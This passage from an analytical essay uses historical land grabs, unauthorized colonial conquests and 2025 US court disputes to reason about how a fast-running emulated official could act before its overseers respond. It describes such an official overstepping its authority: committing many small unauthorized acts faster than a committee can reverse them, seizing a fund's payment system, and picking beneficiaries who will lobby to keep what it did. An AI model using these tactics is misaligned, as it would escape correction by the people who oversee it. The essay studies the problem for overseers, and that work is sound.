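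The places seized are often worth so little that the motive is unclear. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the people responsible often want to be seen seizing land, and that many of these attempts arise from career incentives inside armed forces. *Taking Territory* likewise emphasizes national image, domestic politics and ambitious officers. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* finds that unrest at home makes land grabs more likely. It also finds that leaders who face a high risk of overthrow and lack good information about their rival tend to choose grabs that are more likely to escalate.

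If the same is true of officials, overseers can't assume an act is harmless just because the official gains little from it. They should also be careful about letting an official know that dismissal is likely before removing the official's powers.

### How often seizures lead to war, and how often they last

In his 2018 slides, Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which 28 are unique cases. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure.

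Challengers seize only islands that they expect the owner to let go, so the 97 percent figure mostly reflects how well they choose, not the chance of avoiding war after seizing just any island. For the same reason, a committee that had let all of an official's unauthorized acts stand would have learned little about how it would respond to a bigger one.

Challengers also miscalculate. Land grabs rarely lead to war, but according to the Dickey Center's summary, miscalculated ones have caused many of the wars since 1945. Wars between states are rare, so a few miscalculated land grabs can account for a large share of them.

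Many seizures that don't lead to war still fail. About two thirds of victims immediately try to reverse their loss, and most of these attempts succeed, which implies that victims undo at least a third of all seizures. Colas reports that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to stop it. Challengers tend to expect an easy gain, so they may well leave when they meet strong resistance.

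These results are more encouraging for overseers than the count of 112 alone. A land grab usually lasts because the owner decides not to fight, and owners who do fight often get their land back.

### Crimea, the Falklands and Kargil

Three well-known cases show that speed and surprise are not enough.

In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, soldiers without insignia took over government buildings in Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula less than three weeks later. Colas notes that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, but suffered only one casualty. The new government in Kyiv had troops in Crimea but did not order them to fight. Russia already had forces at its naval base there and could easily have sent more. Inkstick's *Beneath the State Part II* adds that the United States could not have intervened in time to stop the seizure,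 and would have risked nuclear escalation by trying to reverse it. The seizure therefore pre-empted the United States but not Ukraine, which could still have ordered its troops to fight.

Argentine troops landed in the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982, and the small British garrison surrendered the same day. Britain needed weeks to send a fleet to the South Atlantic, and the Argentine force did not surrender until June 14, ten weeks after the landing. The delay made little difference to the outcome because Britain could still retake the islands when its fleet arrived. *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (Kofman 2020) describes the Falklands as a classic example of leaders believing that the other side wouldn't fight.

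The Kargil seizure was the best hidden of the three. Over the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left because of the cold. India did not discover them until May. The posts overlooked a road that supplied Indian forces farther north, so India was unwilling to leave them in Pakistani hands. Its army fought uphill to retake many of them, and in July Pakistan withdrew from others under American pressure. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan may have hoped this would make India more cautious.

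Argentina finished seizing territory from Britain, and Pakistan from India, before the owner could respond, but both misjudged what the owner would do next. Russia judged Ukraine's immediate response correctly. It was also much stronger than Ukraine, while Britain and India could each defeat the force that had taken their land.

Small size didn't decide these cases either. Crimea was by far the largest and most populated of the three places, but its owner did not fight. Kofman calls it an outlier for its size. The other owners fought for the Falklands, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and for the posts above Kargil, where nobody lived. A small target makes an owner more likely on average to accept the loss, but the owner may still care a great deal about a small place, especially one that overlooks an important road.

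In each case the owner could in principle take the land back, because land stays where it is. Britain's fleet took weeks to reach the Falklands and could still recover them. If an emulated official spent a fund's money in an afternoon, a response that slow might come too late to recover any of it.

### How widely the term applies

Kofman objects that defense analysts use "fait accompli" for almost any fast attack, including a Russian conquest of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He considers these ordinary wars of conquest, because anyone invading an entire country should expect its army to fight. If adversaries had a fait accompli strategy against American allies, he argues, they would have tried it regularly.

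By Kofman's definition, RAND's Baltic games did not simulate a fait accompli. The objection is reasonable when applied to Altman's data, because the success of small land grabs is weak evidence of whether an invasion of Estonia would succeed. But the lack of such invasions could also mean that the alliance has deterred them. In 2022, two years after Kofman wrote, Russia tried to quickly take over Ukraine, a large country that was not an American ally. The attempt became a long war, which supports Kofman's view that such conquests are hard to complete, but it also shows that a government can believe otherwise.

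Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, uses the term more broadly than Altman does, to include gradual acts as well as sudden ones, and acts unrelated to seizing territory. One of his examples is Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956. President Nasser issued a decree taking control of the company that ran the canal, which is much closer to what a public official could do than landing troops on an island. The decree helped to provoke an invasion by Israel, Britain and France, but the invaders withdrew under international pressure and Egypt kept the canal.

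Kofman accepts a further kind of fait accompli, which aims to gain a better position for later. In June 1999 Russian troops hurried to the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, and occupied it before NATO's peacekeepers could. Whoever holds an airport can decide which planes arrive next, even though it covers little land. An official who took control of the fund's payment system would be making a similar move, which could lead to a transfer of power.

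The broader definition fits emulated officials better, but nobody has counted decrees and seized airports as carefully as Altman has counted land grabs. His figures are therefore good evidence only about acceptance. They don't measure how often a faction takes over its own government, for instance, because they cover only land that one state takes from another. A study of coups would be more useful for that.

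### Many small acts

Altman's record of land grabs supports a worry about many small acts more than a worry about one sudden takeover. Those that last are mostly small and in disputed territory, and they last because the state that loses the land chooses not to fight. An emulated official could make similar small gains by using vaguely defined powers in parts of the budget that no committee member watches.

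The comparison is imperfect because a state that wants its land back may have to go to war, while a committee can often reverse an official's act by passing a motion. Overseers should therefore accept fewer losses than states do. But each reversal takes some of the committee's limited time. Suppose the fund's committee meets one day a week and needs half a day to investigate and reverse each unauthorized act. If the official commits one such act a week, the committee can reverse it and have half a day left for other business. If the official commits ten, at least eight will stand, even if the committee does nothing else and every member objects to all ten.

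A speedup would make this easier. States seem to attempt about one land grab a year worldwide, partly because each needs planning, troops and a suitable opportunity. At *s* = 120, an official could prepare all ten acts in one week, spending 12 weeks of subjective time on each. The official could also wait for openings. Altman suggests China might exploit one in the Spratlys if a storm forced other countries to evacuate their posts there.

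The acts can also build on one another, as in Fearon's model, so *Salami Tactics* treats each step in a series as more important than an isolated seizure. Ten changes to the fund's accounting rules might each be worth little but together make the next year's spending impossible to audit.

Overseers can sometimes respond with a fait accompli of their own. Altman suggests that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, Japan might occupy the smaller ones that were still empty instead of attacking or giving in. Similarly, a committee that had lost control of one account could move the rest of the fund's money out of the official's reach. It would have to move the money before the official did, so the official's speed would again be an advantage.

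## Frontier officials who acted before their governments could reply

Altman counts each land grab as the act of a state, but governments sometimes learned of a seizure only after their own officers had carried it out. In 1852, sending a message from London to Burma and getting an answer took about four months, long enough for an officer there to start a war. An emulated official running at 120 times human speed (*s* = 120) would experience a one-day wait for a committee's answer as about four months.

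The political scientist Nicholas Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, calls these seizures "inadvertent expansion" because the leaders who gained the territory had not planned to take it. Anderson's later book, *Inadvertent Expansion*, gives the full theory, a count of cases and several detailed case histories.

### Anderson's two steps

First, an officer, colonial official or trader on the frontier takes territory without permission. Leaders in the capital then find out and either accept or reject the territory.

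The first step is a principal-agent problem. Leaders in a capital tend to be cautious because they have to think about the whole empire and its relations with other powers, while a frontier officer sees a nearby threat, or a rich city with weak walls, and wants to act at once. Some officers also hope for promotion or fame.

Governments had three ways to control these officials, and none worked well. They could appoint obedient officers, but they had too many remote and unpopular posts to fill. They could punish disobedience, but the public often admired a conqueror. They could try to watch their agents closely, but letters were too slow for that. Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, complained about one official in 1878, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." The next year that official's forces conquered the Zulu kingdom without London's permission.

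### Why leaders kept what they had not asked for

Anderson finds that leaders usually accepted the territory, and gives three main reasons.

The first is that the agent had already spent the money and lives needed for the conquest. Keeping the territory could make sense even to a leader who ignored past spending, as economists advise. Suppose a province is worth 10 to an empire, and would cost 8 to conquer and 5 to govern. No sensible minister would order the conquest, because the total cost of 13 is more than the province is worth. But once an officer has conquered it, the empire only has to pay the 5 to govern it, so it gains by keeping the province.

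The second reason is pressure at home. Newspapers, the public and the opposition tended to side with their countrymen whoever had started the fight, and agents encouraged this. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if they got into trouble.

The third is prestige. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur region, on Russia's border with China, without permission. A reply from Saint Petersburg would have taken at least five months. When Czar Nicholas I learned of the annexation, he declared, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered." Leaders who had never wanted a place could still fear looking weak if they gave it up. Many also preferred to accept an annexation quickly rather than admit publicly that they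 had lost control.

In Anderson's account, leaders who refused to accept a conquest most often did so because of danger from abroad. They gave territory back when keeping it seemed likely to bring economic isolation, a war with a strong local state, or a crisis with another great power. Governments sometimes run such risks on purpose, but then they can choose the moment and prepare, which they can't do when an officer's conquest surprises them.

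Much of this would apply to the investment fund. By Monday the fund has paid its deposits and the companies that won the contracts are lobbying to keep them. To cancel the contracts, the committee would have to admit that it lost control over a weekend. These pressures would add to the voting problem that can keep divided legislators from restoring an old policy. An official who knew this history could choose contracts with well-connected beneficiaries, much as Rhodes chose his recruits. National prestige would probably matter less, since a committee that cancels a contract isn't retreating from a foreign enemy.

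### What the telegraph changed

Anderson found 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took inhabited or claimed territory by force or coercion. In 55 of the 251 cases with good enough records to classify (22 percent), nobody in the capital had authorized the seizure beforehand. Anderson then compared territories with and without a station on the global telegraph network. The published figures imply the following counts.

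| | Authorized | Unauthorized | Share unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 121 | 10 | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 75 | 45 | 38% |
| All cases | 196 | 55 | 22% |

Part of this difference could come from other changes over the same period, or from nearby places getting the telegraph first. Anderson therefore adjusted for the year, the distance from the capital, whether the seizure was part of a wider war, the great power's strength, and several other factors. After these adjustments, a seizure was still about 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorized where there was a telegraph station, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 9 to 38 points). Distance made no measurable difference, which suggests that slow communication mattered more than distance itself.

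The 22 percent is a share of successful expansions only, so it doesn't measure how often frontier officials disobeyed or how often their governments refused to go along. If a governor seized a town and the capital quietly told him to give it back, the episode may not appear in any history book. Anderson also suspects that leaders covered up some cases to avoid embarrassment, which would make the true share higher.

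The telegraph also made it easier for ministers to direct conquests themselves, and more authorized conquests would lower the unauthorized share even if officers disobeyed just as often. We can't tell how much of the drop came from officers disobeying less without knowing how many had the chance to seize territory and didn't.

The telegraph did not end unauthorized seizures. Anderson's notes list the ten that happened despite it, six of them during the First World War, when colonial forces and navies overran German possessions. The last was Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932. There are no documented cases by great powers since then, but Anderson cites data from Altman and Lee suggesting that soldiers may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five conquest attempts since 1950. Most of these examples come from smaller states whose governments had weak control of their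 armies.

### Historical delays at an emulation's speed

Overseers would have to answer in 1/120 of the historical reply time for the wait to feel the same to an official at *s* = 120.

| Place and year | Time to get a reply | Equivalent reply lag at *s* = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Amur region, 1850 | At least 5 months | About 30 hours |
| Burma, 1852 | About 4 months | 1 day |
| Russian Central Asia, 1864–65 | At least 2 months | About 12 hours |
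| Hanoi, 1873 | At least 3 weeks | About 4 hours |
| Hanoi, 1882 | At least 12 days | About 2½ hours |

A committee that answered every question within four hours would be doing very well, but to the emulated official it would be as remote as Paris was from Hanoi in 1873. Later events in Hanoi showed that an officer that far from his government could conquer a region.

The conversion applies only to thinking, though. During the four months a frontier officer waited for a reply, his soldiers could march and his supplies could arrive. An emulated official who waits a day has only a day for such physical work. The history is therefore a better guide to acts that software carries out than to acts that need an army or a building crew.

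### Burma and Tashkent

The Burmese war began with a dispute over fines. In the summer of 1851, officials in Rangoon fined the masters of two British ships £55 and £70, and the masters demanded £1,920 in compensation. These figures come from The Spectator's 1853 review of Richard Cobden's pamphlet against the war, *How Wars Are Got Up in India*. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India, sent Commodore George Lambert to Rangoon with warships to settle the matter.

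According to Lost Footsteps' *Second Anglo-Burmese War*, Dalhousie demanded that the Burmese cancel the fines and dismiss the governor of Rangoon, and they quickly agreed. Lambert then quarreled with the new governor, blockaded the port and seized a ship that belonged to the king. British forces captured Rangoon in April 1852, and in December Dalhousie annexed Lower Burma.

Lambert started the blockade in January, so an answer from London to his first report could not have arrived until about May, after Rangoon had fallen. Parliament was still arguing about his conduct in June 1853. According to Hansard, the record of its debates, one speaker complained that Lambert had disregarded "very emphatic directions" to avoid hostilities until he had communicated with India.

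India was much closer than London, so the four-month delay does not explain why Lambert failed to ask first. The delay mattered more when Dalhousie decided to back Lambert and widen the war, because ministers in London could not respond in time to change that decision.

Russia's conquest of Tashkent, then the largest city in Central Asia, shows the effect of the delay more clearly. In 1864 Major General Mikhail Cherniaev had orders to take one town and connect two lines of Russian forts. He did so by the end of June, then captured the city of Chimkent in September on what he called his own responsibility. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late" and asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev wouldn't go on to Tashkent.

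Cherniaev attacked Tashkent a few days after taking Chimkent, and failed. In November the foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, assured the other European powers that Russia would advance no further. In February 1865 Miliutin sent word that Cherniaev should do nothing without specific orders and reinforcements, and Gorchakov wrote that the government had decided against taking Tashkent.

Cherniaev set out again in late April. On May 2 he wrote to his superior in Orenburg that a threat from the neighboring state of Bukhara forced him to advance without waiting for reinforcements. Orenburg had a telegraph line to Saint Petersburg, but messages took a month to travel between Orenburg and the front. Even if everyone had answered at once, no order to stop could have reached Cherniaev before early July, and Tashkent surrendered on June 17.

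The reaction in the capital fits the theory. Gorchakov complained of insubordination but wrote, "We cannot retreat now." The czar called the affair glorious and ordered rewards. Britain, the rival whose response Gorchakov had feared, did little. Russia formally annexed the city in August 1866.

By then the government had dismissed Cherniaev for continuing to disobey orders and for mismanaging the occupation's finances. It recalled him in November 1865, but he did not reach the capital until the end of April. Overseers who controlled the computers running an emulation could at least pause it where it was.

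Historians disagree about how unauthorized the conquest was. Morrison, in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'*, argues that the government at least tacitly authorized the 1865 assault, since the War Ministry and the governors of Orenburg had been calling for the capture of Tashkent since the late 1850s. If he is right, Cherniaev did what some of his superiors wanted and others opposed. That would weaken the case as evidence about slow replies, and it also shows how much Anderson's count depends on judgments about what leaders had agreed to. It would be little better for overseers, because an official who knows that the committee is divided can act for the members who would welcome the result.

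Replacing Cherniaev did not solve the problem. Konstantin von Kaufman, the general who took over the region in 1867, assured the czar that he did not fear supervision. Anderson recounts that in 1868 Kaufman conquered Bukhara without authorization and refused an order to give it back. In 1871 he occupied the Ili region of western China, and Russia returned most of it ten years later because China was prepared to fight for it. Kaufman may have been a poor choice, but a government that emulated someone with a reputation for obedience would also be betting that the person would behave the same way in a very different job.

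### Manchuria, where messages were fast

Japan's leaders lost control of their army in Manchuria, in northeastern China, even though they could reach it by telegraph. That army, the Kwantung Army, guarded a small leased territory and a railway. In July 1929, two of its officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, began planning to take the whole region. They designed a series of operations, each setting off the next, so that the invasion would be hard to stop once it had started.

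Rumors of a plot reached Tokyo in August 1931. On September 15 the foreign minister received a telegram saying that the army was assembling troops and bringing out ammunition. The War Ministry sent a general named Tatekawa to stop whatever was planned, but an accomplice at army headquarters also used the telegraph, to warn the plotters: "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first to avoid implicating him." They moved the invasion forward from September 27 to September 18, the day Tatekawa was due. When he arrived, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

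At 10:20 that night a Kwantung Army lieutenant blew up a section of the railway. The army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks in Mukden. Within four hours it had asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and agreed to contain the fighting. By one in the afternoon the Kwantung Army held Mukden, and by three it held Changchun, a city at the northern end of the railway. At six that evening the war minister sent the order not to widen the conflict.

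In Anderson's account, almost 20 hours therefore passed between the explosion and the order. Sending the order took little of that time. Ministers had to assemble, work out what had happened and agree on a response before the war minister could pass on the order. An official at *s* = 120 would have had more than three months to think in that time.

The army ignored the order it received, and Tokyo had months to send more, so speed can't explain what happened afterward. Troops occupied another city, Kirin, by September 21. On September 23 the cabinet told the army to stay out of northern Manchuria, but the army went there in November and completed the conquest in February 1932.

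The cabinet had little power to enforce them. Japan's constitution placed the armed forces under the emperor instead of the cabinet, and a military minister could bring the government down by resigning. The army also supplied most of the news from Manchuria. The public and the press strongly supported the invasion, and opposing it was dangerous. An ultranationalist had shot the previous prime minister, and army officers plotted a coup in October. The day after the invasion began, Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro said, "I am quite powerless to restrain the military." His government fell in December.

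At first ministers also feared that the Soviet Union would intervene or that other countries would cut off trade. Neither happened, and each success made the ministers' warnings less convincing. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, largely accepted the conquest but still wanted stricter control of the army. Young officers murdered him in May 1932. Ishiwara and Itagaki were promoted.

On the first day in Manchuria, the army pre-empted its government. The later months look more like the result of a transfer of power, except that the army had held much of that power for decades. An emulated official who already controlled the fund's payments and reports could be just as hard to stop, even if the committee replied within the hour.

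A fast planner might also have given Tokyo less warning. Ishiwara and Itagaki spent two years on their plans, which would be six calendar days at *s* = 120. But they spent some of that time training troops and winning allies, which a speedup would not have shortened much.

### A conquest that France gave back

Anderson describes how France rejected one conquest of Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam, and accepted a very similar one ten years later. In July 1873 the French prime minister told Admiral Dupré, the governor of French-held southern Vietnam, not to engage France in Tonkin for any reason. Dupré sent a young naval officer, François Garnier, to Hanoi with about 80 men to settle a trade dispute. Dupré ordered Garnier in writing to abstain from intervention, but Garnier told his brother that he had "carte blanche", so Dupré may have said something different in private.

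Within five days of arriving, Garnier had decided to attack. Reinforcements and a trader's guards had brought his force to about 450, and on November 20 it captured Hanoi's citadel in under two hours. By December 17 he had taken the main towns of the region. Four days later the Black Flags, a group of Chinese river pirates, ambushed and killed him.

Dupré had known about the attack on the citadel since the end of November and had tried to use it to force a treaty on the Vietnamese court. He telegraphed Paris on January 4, after hearing of Garnier's death. Three days later the colonial minister ordered him to leave Tonkin. French troops had withdrawn by February, more than two months after the attack.

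French leaders had strong reasons to refuse. Prussia had defeated France less than three years earlier, France had no allies, and ministers worried about how Germany and Britain would react. The public showed little interest in Tonkin, so giving it up did the government little political harm at home.

In April 1882 another naval officer, Henri Rivière, captured the same citadel, although his orders had ended with the advice to "avoid gunfire". This time ministers let him stay but told him to go no further. After months of waiting, he seized a port and a second citadel in March 1883, and wrote to a friend that the government would now "be forced to move on the Tonkin question." The Black Flags killed him too, in May, but France still took the region by August.

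Anderson attributes the different outcomes to French leaders seeing less risk in 1883. This is plausible because the two conquests were similar, but France had also recovered from its defeat, and its leaders now worried more about prestige. Two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The leaders also misjudged the risk, since the conquest led to a war with China that December. Overseers may make the same mistake when they accept an official's act because it looks safe, particularly if the official wrote the risk assessment.

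A government's refusal can take much longer to enforce than it did in 1874. In September 1919 the Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio marched on the Adriatic port of Fiume and proclaimed it part of Italy. Soldiers ordered to stop him joined him instead. The government in Rome depended on American loans, and the United States insisted that he leave, so within two weeks Italy's political and military leaders had agreed to oppose him. Removing him still took 15 months and, in the end, a warship firing on his palace. A committee's order to freeze an account similarly depends on staff willing to carry it out.

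### More records, but no more time to read them

The telegraph let leaders reply to their officials faster, and it also gave them more information, because consuls and other observers could report quickly. We can't tell from Anderson's data which change did more to reduce unauthorized seizures. The difference matters for emulated officials, because their overseers could have far better information than any nineteenth-century minister but would be much slower relative to the official they oversee.

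A computer running an emulation could log every document the official opened and every message the official sent. Frontier officers were not monitored this closely. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who led French forces in Algeria, recommended that commanders burn their instructions so they would not be tempted to read them. A log would at least show whether an emulated official had opened a message from the committee. It would also make it harder for the official to invent a threat, as the Kwantung Army did when it blew up its own railway.

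But overseers would struggle to read such a log in time, and the cases suggest that information alone often would not have been enough. Cherniaev announced his advance on Tashkent in a letter that arrived too late to be useful, and Tokyo had a warning three days before the invasion. Complete records would probably help overseers most after the act, when they must decide whether to believe the official's reasons and whether to let the result stand.

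Frontier officers could also argue that the situation would change before a reply arrived, an excuse that a fast official would usually lack. Sometimes the situation did change. While Cherniaev was besieging Tashkent, Bukharan troops slipped into the city and took over its defense. A reply to Burma took four months, long enough for an enemy to raise an army. An emulated official who waits a day may feel just as impatient, but only a day will have passed in the rest of the world. Overseers could therefore require permission for irreversible acts at much less risk than nineteenth-century ministers could. The exceptions are emergencies that unfold in minutes, such as an attack on the government's computers, in which waiting a day could do as much harm as waiting four months did on the frontier.

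## When legal review comes after the act

Nineteenth-century ministers replied late because letters were slow. A modern court can hear of an official's act within hours, but the official can often keep going while the judges decide. Two American disputes from 2025 show how much a government can finish in that time, even when officials and judges think at the same speed. Lawmakers had already dealt with this problem in company mergers and public contracts by making the faster side wait.

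### Interim injunctions and irreparable harm

A lawsuit can take years, so courts can issue interim injunctions, which hold a situation in place while the case continues. American federal courts use two main kinds. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but can last until the end of the case.

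The Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Challengers must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm before it is decided. They must also show that the balance of hardships favors them and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment couldn't make up for it. Lost wages usually don't qualify, because an employer can pay them later, but the destruction of a unique document might.

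The test for an injunction picks out acts that a late response can't fix, which are the ones that matter most for pre-emption. But challengers have to discover the act, find a lawyer and convince a judge before the harm happens. The judge has to guess who will win after a few hours of argument, and a higher court can suspend the injunction after an equally brief review.

### The deportation flights of March 15, 2025

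Around March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation against members of a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua. He used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets the president remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. The government did not publish the proclamation until the next afternoon, but some Venezuelans in a Texas detention center had already contacted their lawyers, who guessed what was coming.

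The timeline below comes from Chief Judge James Boasberg's 2025 opinion in *J.G.G. v. Trump*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The flight times come from public tracking data because the government would not supply its own. All times are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five Venezuelan detainees sue |
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg bars the government from removing the five for 14 days |
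| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:00 p.m. | A hearing begins on whether to protect everyone the proclamation covers |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the government's lawyer can find out about any flights |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave Texas |
| Soon after 6:00 p.m. | The hearing resumes, and the lawyer has no flight details to give |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg orders the government to return anyone covered who is in the air |
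| 7:25 p.m. | The written order appears |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| Shortly after midnight | The planes land in El Salvador |

The court acted quickly, giving its oral order 80 minutes after the first takeoff and more than five hours before the planes reached El Salvador. The planes spent several of those hours on the ground in Honduras. Returning people was also physically possible. One Venezuelan woman swore that she flew back to the United States with seven other women after El Salvador refused to take female prisoners.

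So the government pre-empted the court only in part. The planes took off before the court issued its order, but the men were still in US custody when the order came. The government then transferred them to a Salvadoran prison, either because it did not read the order as forbidding this or because it chose to ignore the order. The two sides still dispute which.

That morning, by contrast, government lawyers had told the agencies involved about the 9:40 order, and officials had taken several of the five men off the planes. The court could evidently still get people off planes on the runway when the government cooperated.

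### The government's defense and the appeals

The government maintains that it complied. It points out that both planes had left American airspace before the oral order, and argues that an order against "removing" people could not apply to people already outside the country. The written order left out the oral instruction to bring people back. Neither order mentioned handing custody of the men to another government, and a court may not punish someone for criminal contempt unless the order was clear.

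Boasberg rejected these arguments in April 2025. He found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, on the principle that people must obey a court order, even a mistaken one, until a court reverses it.

By then the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) had vacated the restraining order. It did so on April 7 because the detainees should have challenged their detention where the government was holding them, not in Washington. The Court did not endorse the way the government had removed them, and all nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Act must have notice and a chance to contest it.

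In August 2025 an appeals panel threw out Boasberg's contempt finding, two to one. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations*, the majority found the order too ambiguous to support criminal contempt. It also held that Boasberg had improperly used the threat of contempt to pressure the executive after the Supreme Court vacated the order.

Boasberg resumed the inquiry that fall and ordered government lawyers to testify. The appeals court paused the hearings in December. In April 2026 a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2026) ended the inquiry, again by two to one, because the order "said nothing about transferring custody of the plaintiffs". The majority also objected to a judge investigating high-level deliberations about security and diplomacy.

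Legal scholar Lederman (2026) argues in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* that the panel was wrong and that senior Justice Department officials had planned to disable judicial review. The full appeals court then took up the dispute. At a three-hour hearing on September 29, many judges seemed skeptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The government's lawyer told them that investigating crimes is prosecutors' job. The judges gave no date for a ruling.

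Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness of emergency orders, which is that judges must word them quickly. Boasberg had less than two hours from the start of the hearing to decide what to forbid, and he first had to settle whether the case belonged in his court. An official at *s* = 120 would have had 25 subjective days to study the wording between the oral order and the landing in El Salvador. As with the investment fund, a hurried order is safer if it forbids every further step.

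### What the courts could restore

The planes carried 252 Venezuelan men, 137 of them removed under the proclamation. They spent four months in the Salvadoran prison, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them. On July 18, 2025, El Salvador released all 252 to Venezuela in a deal that freed ten Americans and 80 Venezuelan political prisoners.

The deal changed what a court could usefully order. In June Boasberg had told the government to help the men get the hearings they had missed. In August the appeals court vacated that order because the men were no longer in El Salvador. The case had to start again from new circumstances that the government had helped to create while the appeal was pending.

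In December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the government had denied the men due process. It ordered a remedy in February 2026, eleven months after the flights. *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2026) required the government to let men who had reached a third country fly back at its expense, and to let others file their claims from abroad. Anyone who returned would be detained immediately and might be deported again. The order did not require flights from Venezuela, because the government had warned of damage to American foreign policy. The men's lawyers could say only that at least a handful wanted to continue.

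Even that much is uncertain. The government appealed, and Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* that two of the three judges seemed to doubt that the men had any right to return. The courts could offer a few people a hearing, but they couldn't undo anyone's four months in prison.

### USAID, week by week

Closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, took weeks instead of hours. President Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

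| Days after the freeze | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | The State Department tells aid groups to stop work |
| 15 | USAID announces that it will put nearly all directly hired staff on leave |
| 18 | A judge temporarily blocks the leave |
| 24 | A second judge orders the government to lift its blanket freeze on aid |
| 32 | The first judge lets the leave go ahead |
| 37 | The government says it is ending nearly 5,800 USAID awards |
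| 44 | The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, leaves in place an order to pay for past work |
| 49 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the government has cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programs |

The challengers argued that the president could not close an agency that Congress had created or withhold money that Congress had set aside for it. The government replied that the president has wide authority over foreign affairs and that the contracts allowed the government to cancel them. It also said that staff and contractors should take their complaints to the specialized tribunals for such disputes.

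The first judge, Carl Nichols, withdrew his protection for the staff largely because he accepted that last point and was not convinced that their harm was irreparable. The second, Amir Ali, had forbidden a blanket freeze but left the government free to enforce the terms of individual contracts. The government then announced that it had reviewed the awards individually and was cancelling most of them. It said this complied with the order, though critics called it evasion. Either way, the order against the freeze had lost most of its value within two weeks, much like the committee's orders to the investment fund.

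On the 49th day, Ali ordered the government to pay aid groups for work they had already done, but refused to order it to revive the cancelled contracts. Payment was easier to restore, because late payment is worth nearly as much as prompt payment. But a group that had dismissed its nurses and closed its clinics could not reopen the clinics just because the money arrived.

Later rulings mostly favored the government. In March another judge found that the closure probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later, partly because officials with proper authority seemed to have approved the main decisions. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the aid groups could not bring the constitutional claim on which they had won. On September 26 the Supreme Court let the government withhold about $4 billion in aid while the case continued, but the authority to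 spend that money expired four days later. The justices said their order was not a final judgment, though it was likely to decide whether that money would be spent.

These rulings make it hard to treat USAID as a simple case of courts acting too late. If the law allowed most of what the government did, faster courts should not have blocked it. But USAID had stopped running aid programs by July 1, so a final ruling against the government would have come too late to save the agency.

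### How the courts undid the steel seizure

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court reversed a completed act by a president. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies went to court that night. The next day, a judge refused to stop the seizure, partly because the companies could seek compensation later. On April 29, another judge ruled that the seizure was illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling a day later. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. He returned the mills the same day, and the steelworkers went on strike.

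The courts took 55 days, no faster than in 2025. By day 49 that year, the government had cancelled most of USAID's programs, but the steel mills were still nearly as Truman had found them when the courts finished. His government had told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, so returning the mills took little more than an announcement. When the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in early May, it also protected the status quo by forbidding the government to change wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed.

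Truman also obeyed at once. Nobody had to find the mills, pay for their return or negotiate with a foreign government. A late response can work when the act leaves everything in place and the actor complies, but overseers can't count on either condition.

### Merger notification

Until the late 1970s, American companies could merge without telling the government first. The government could sue afterward, but by then the companies might have combined their factories, dismissed managers and shared trade secrets. People called the quickest deals "midnight mergers". In the best-known case, El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957. The government sued that year and the Supreme Court ordered a breakup in 1964, but El Paso did not complete it until 1974 and kept the profits from the merger in the meantime.

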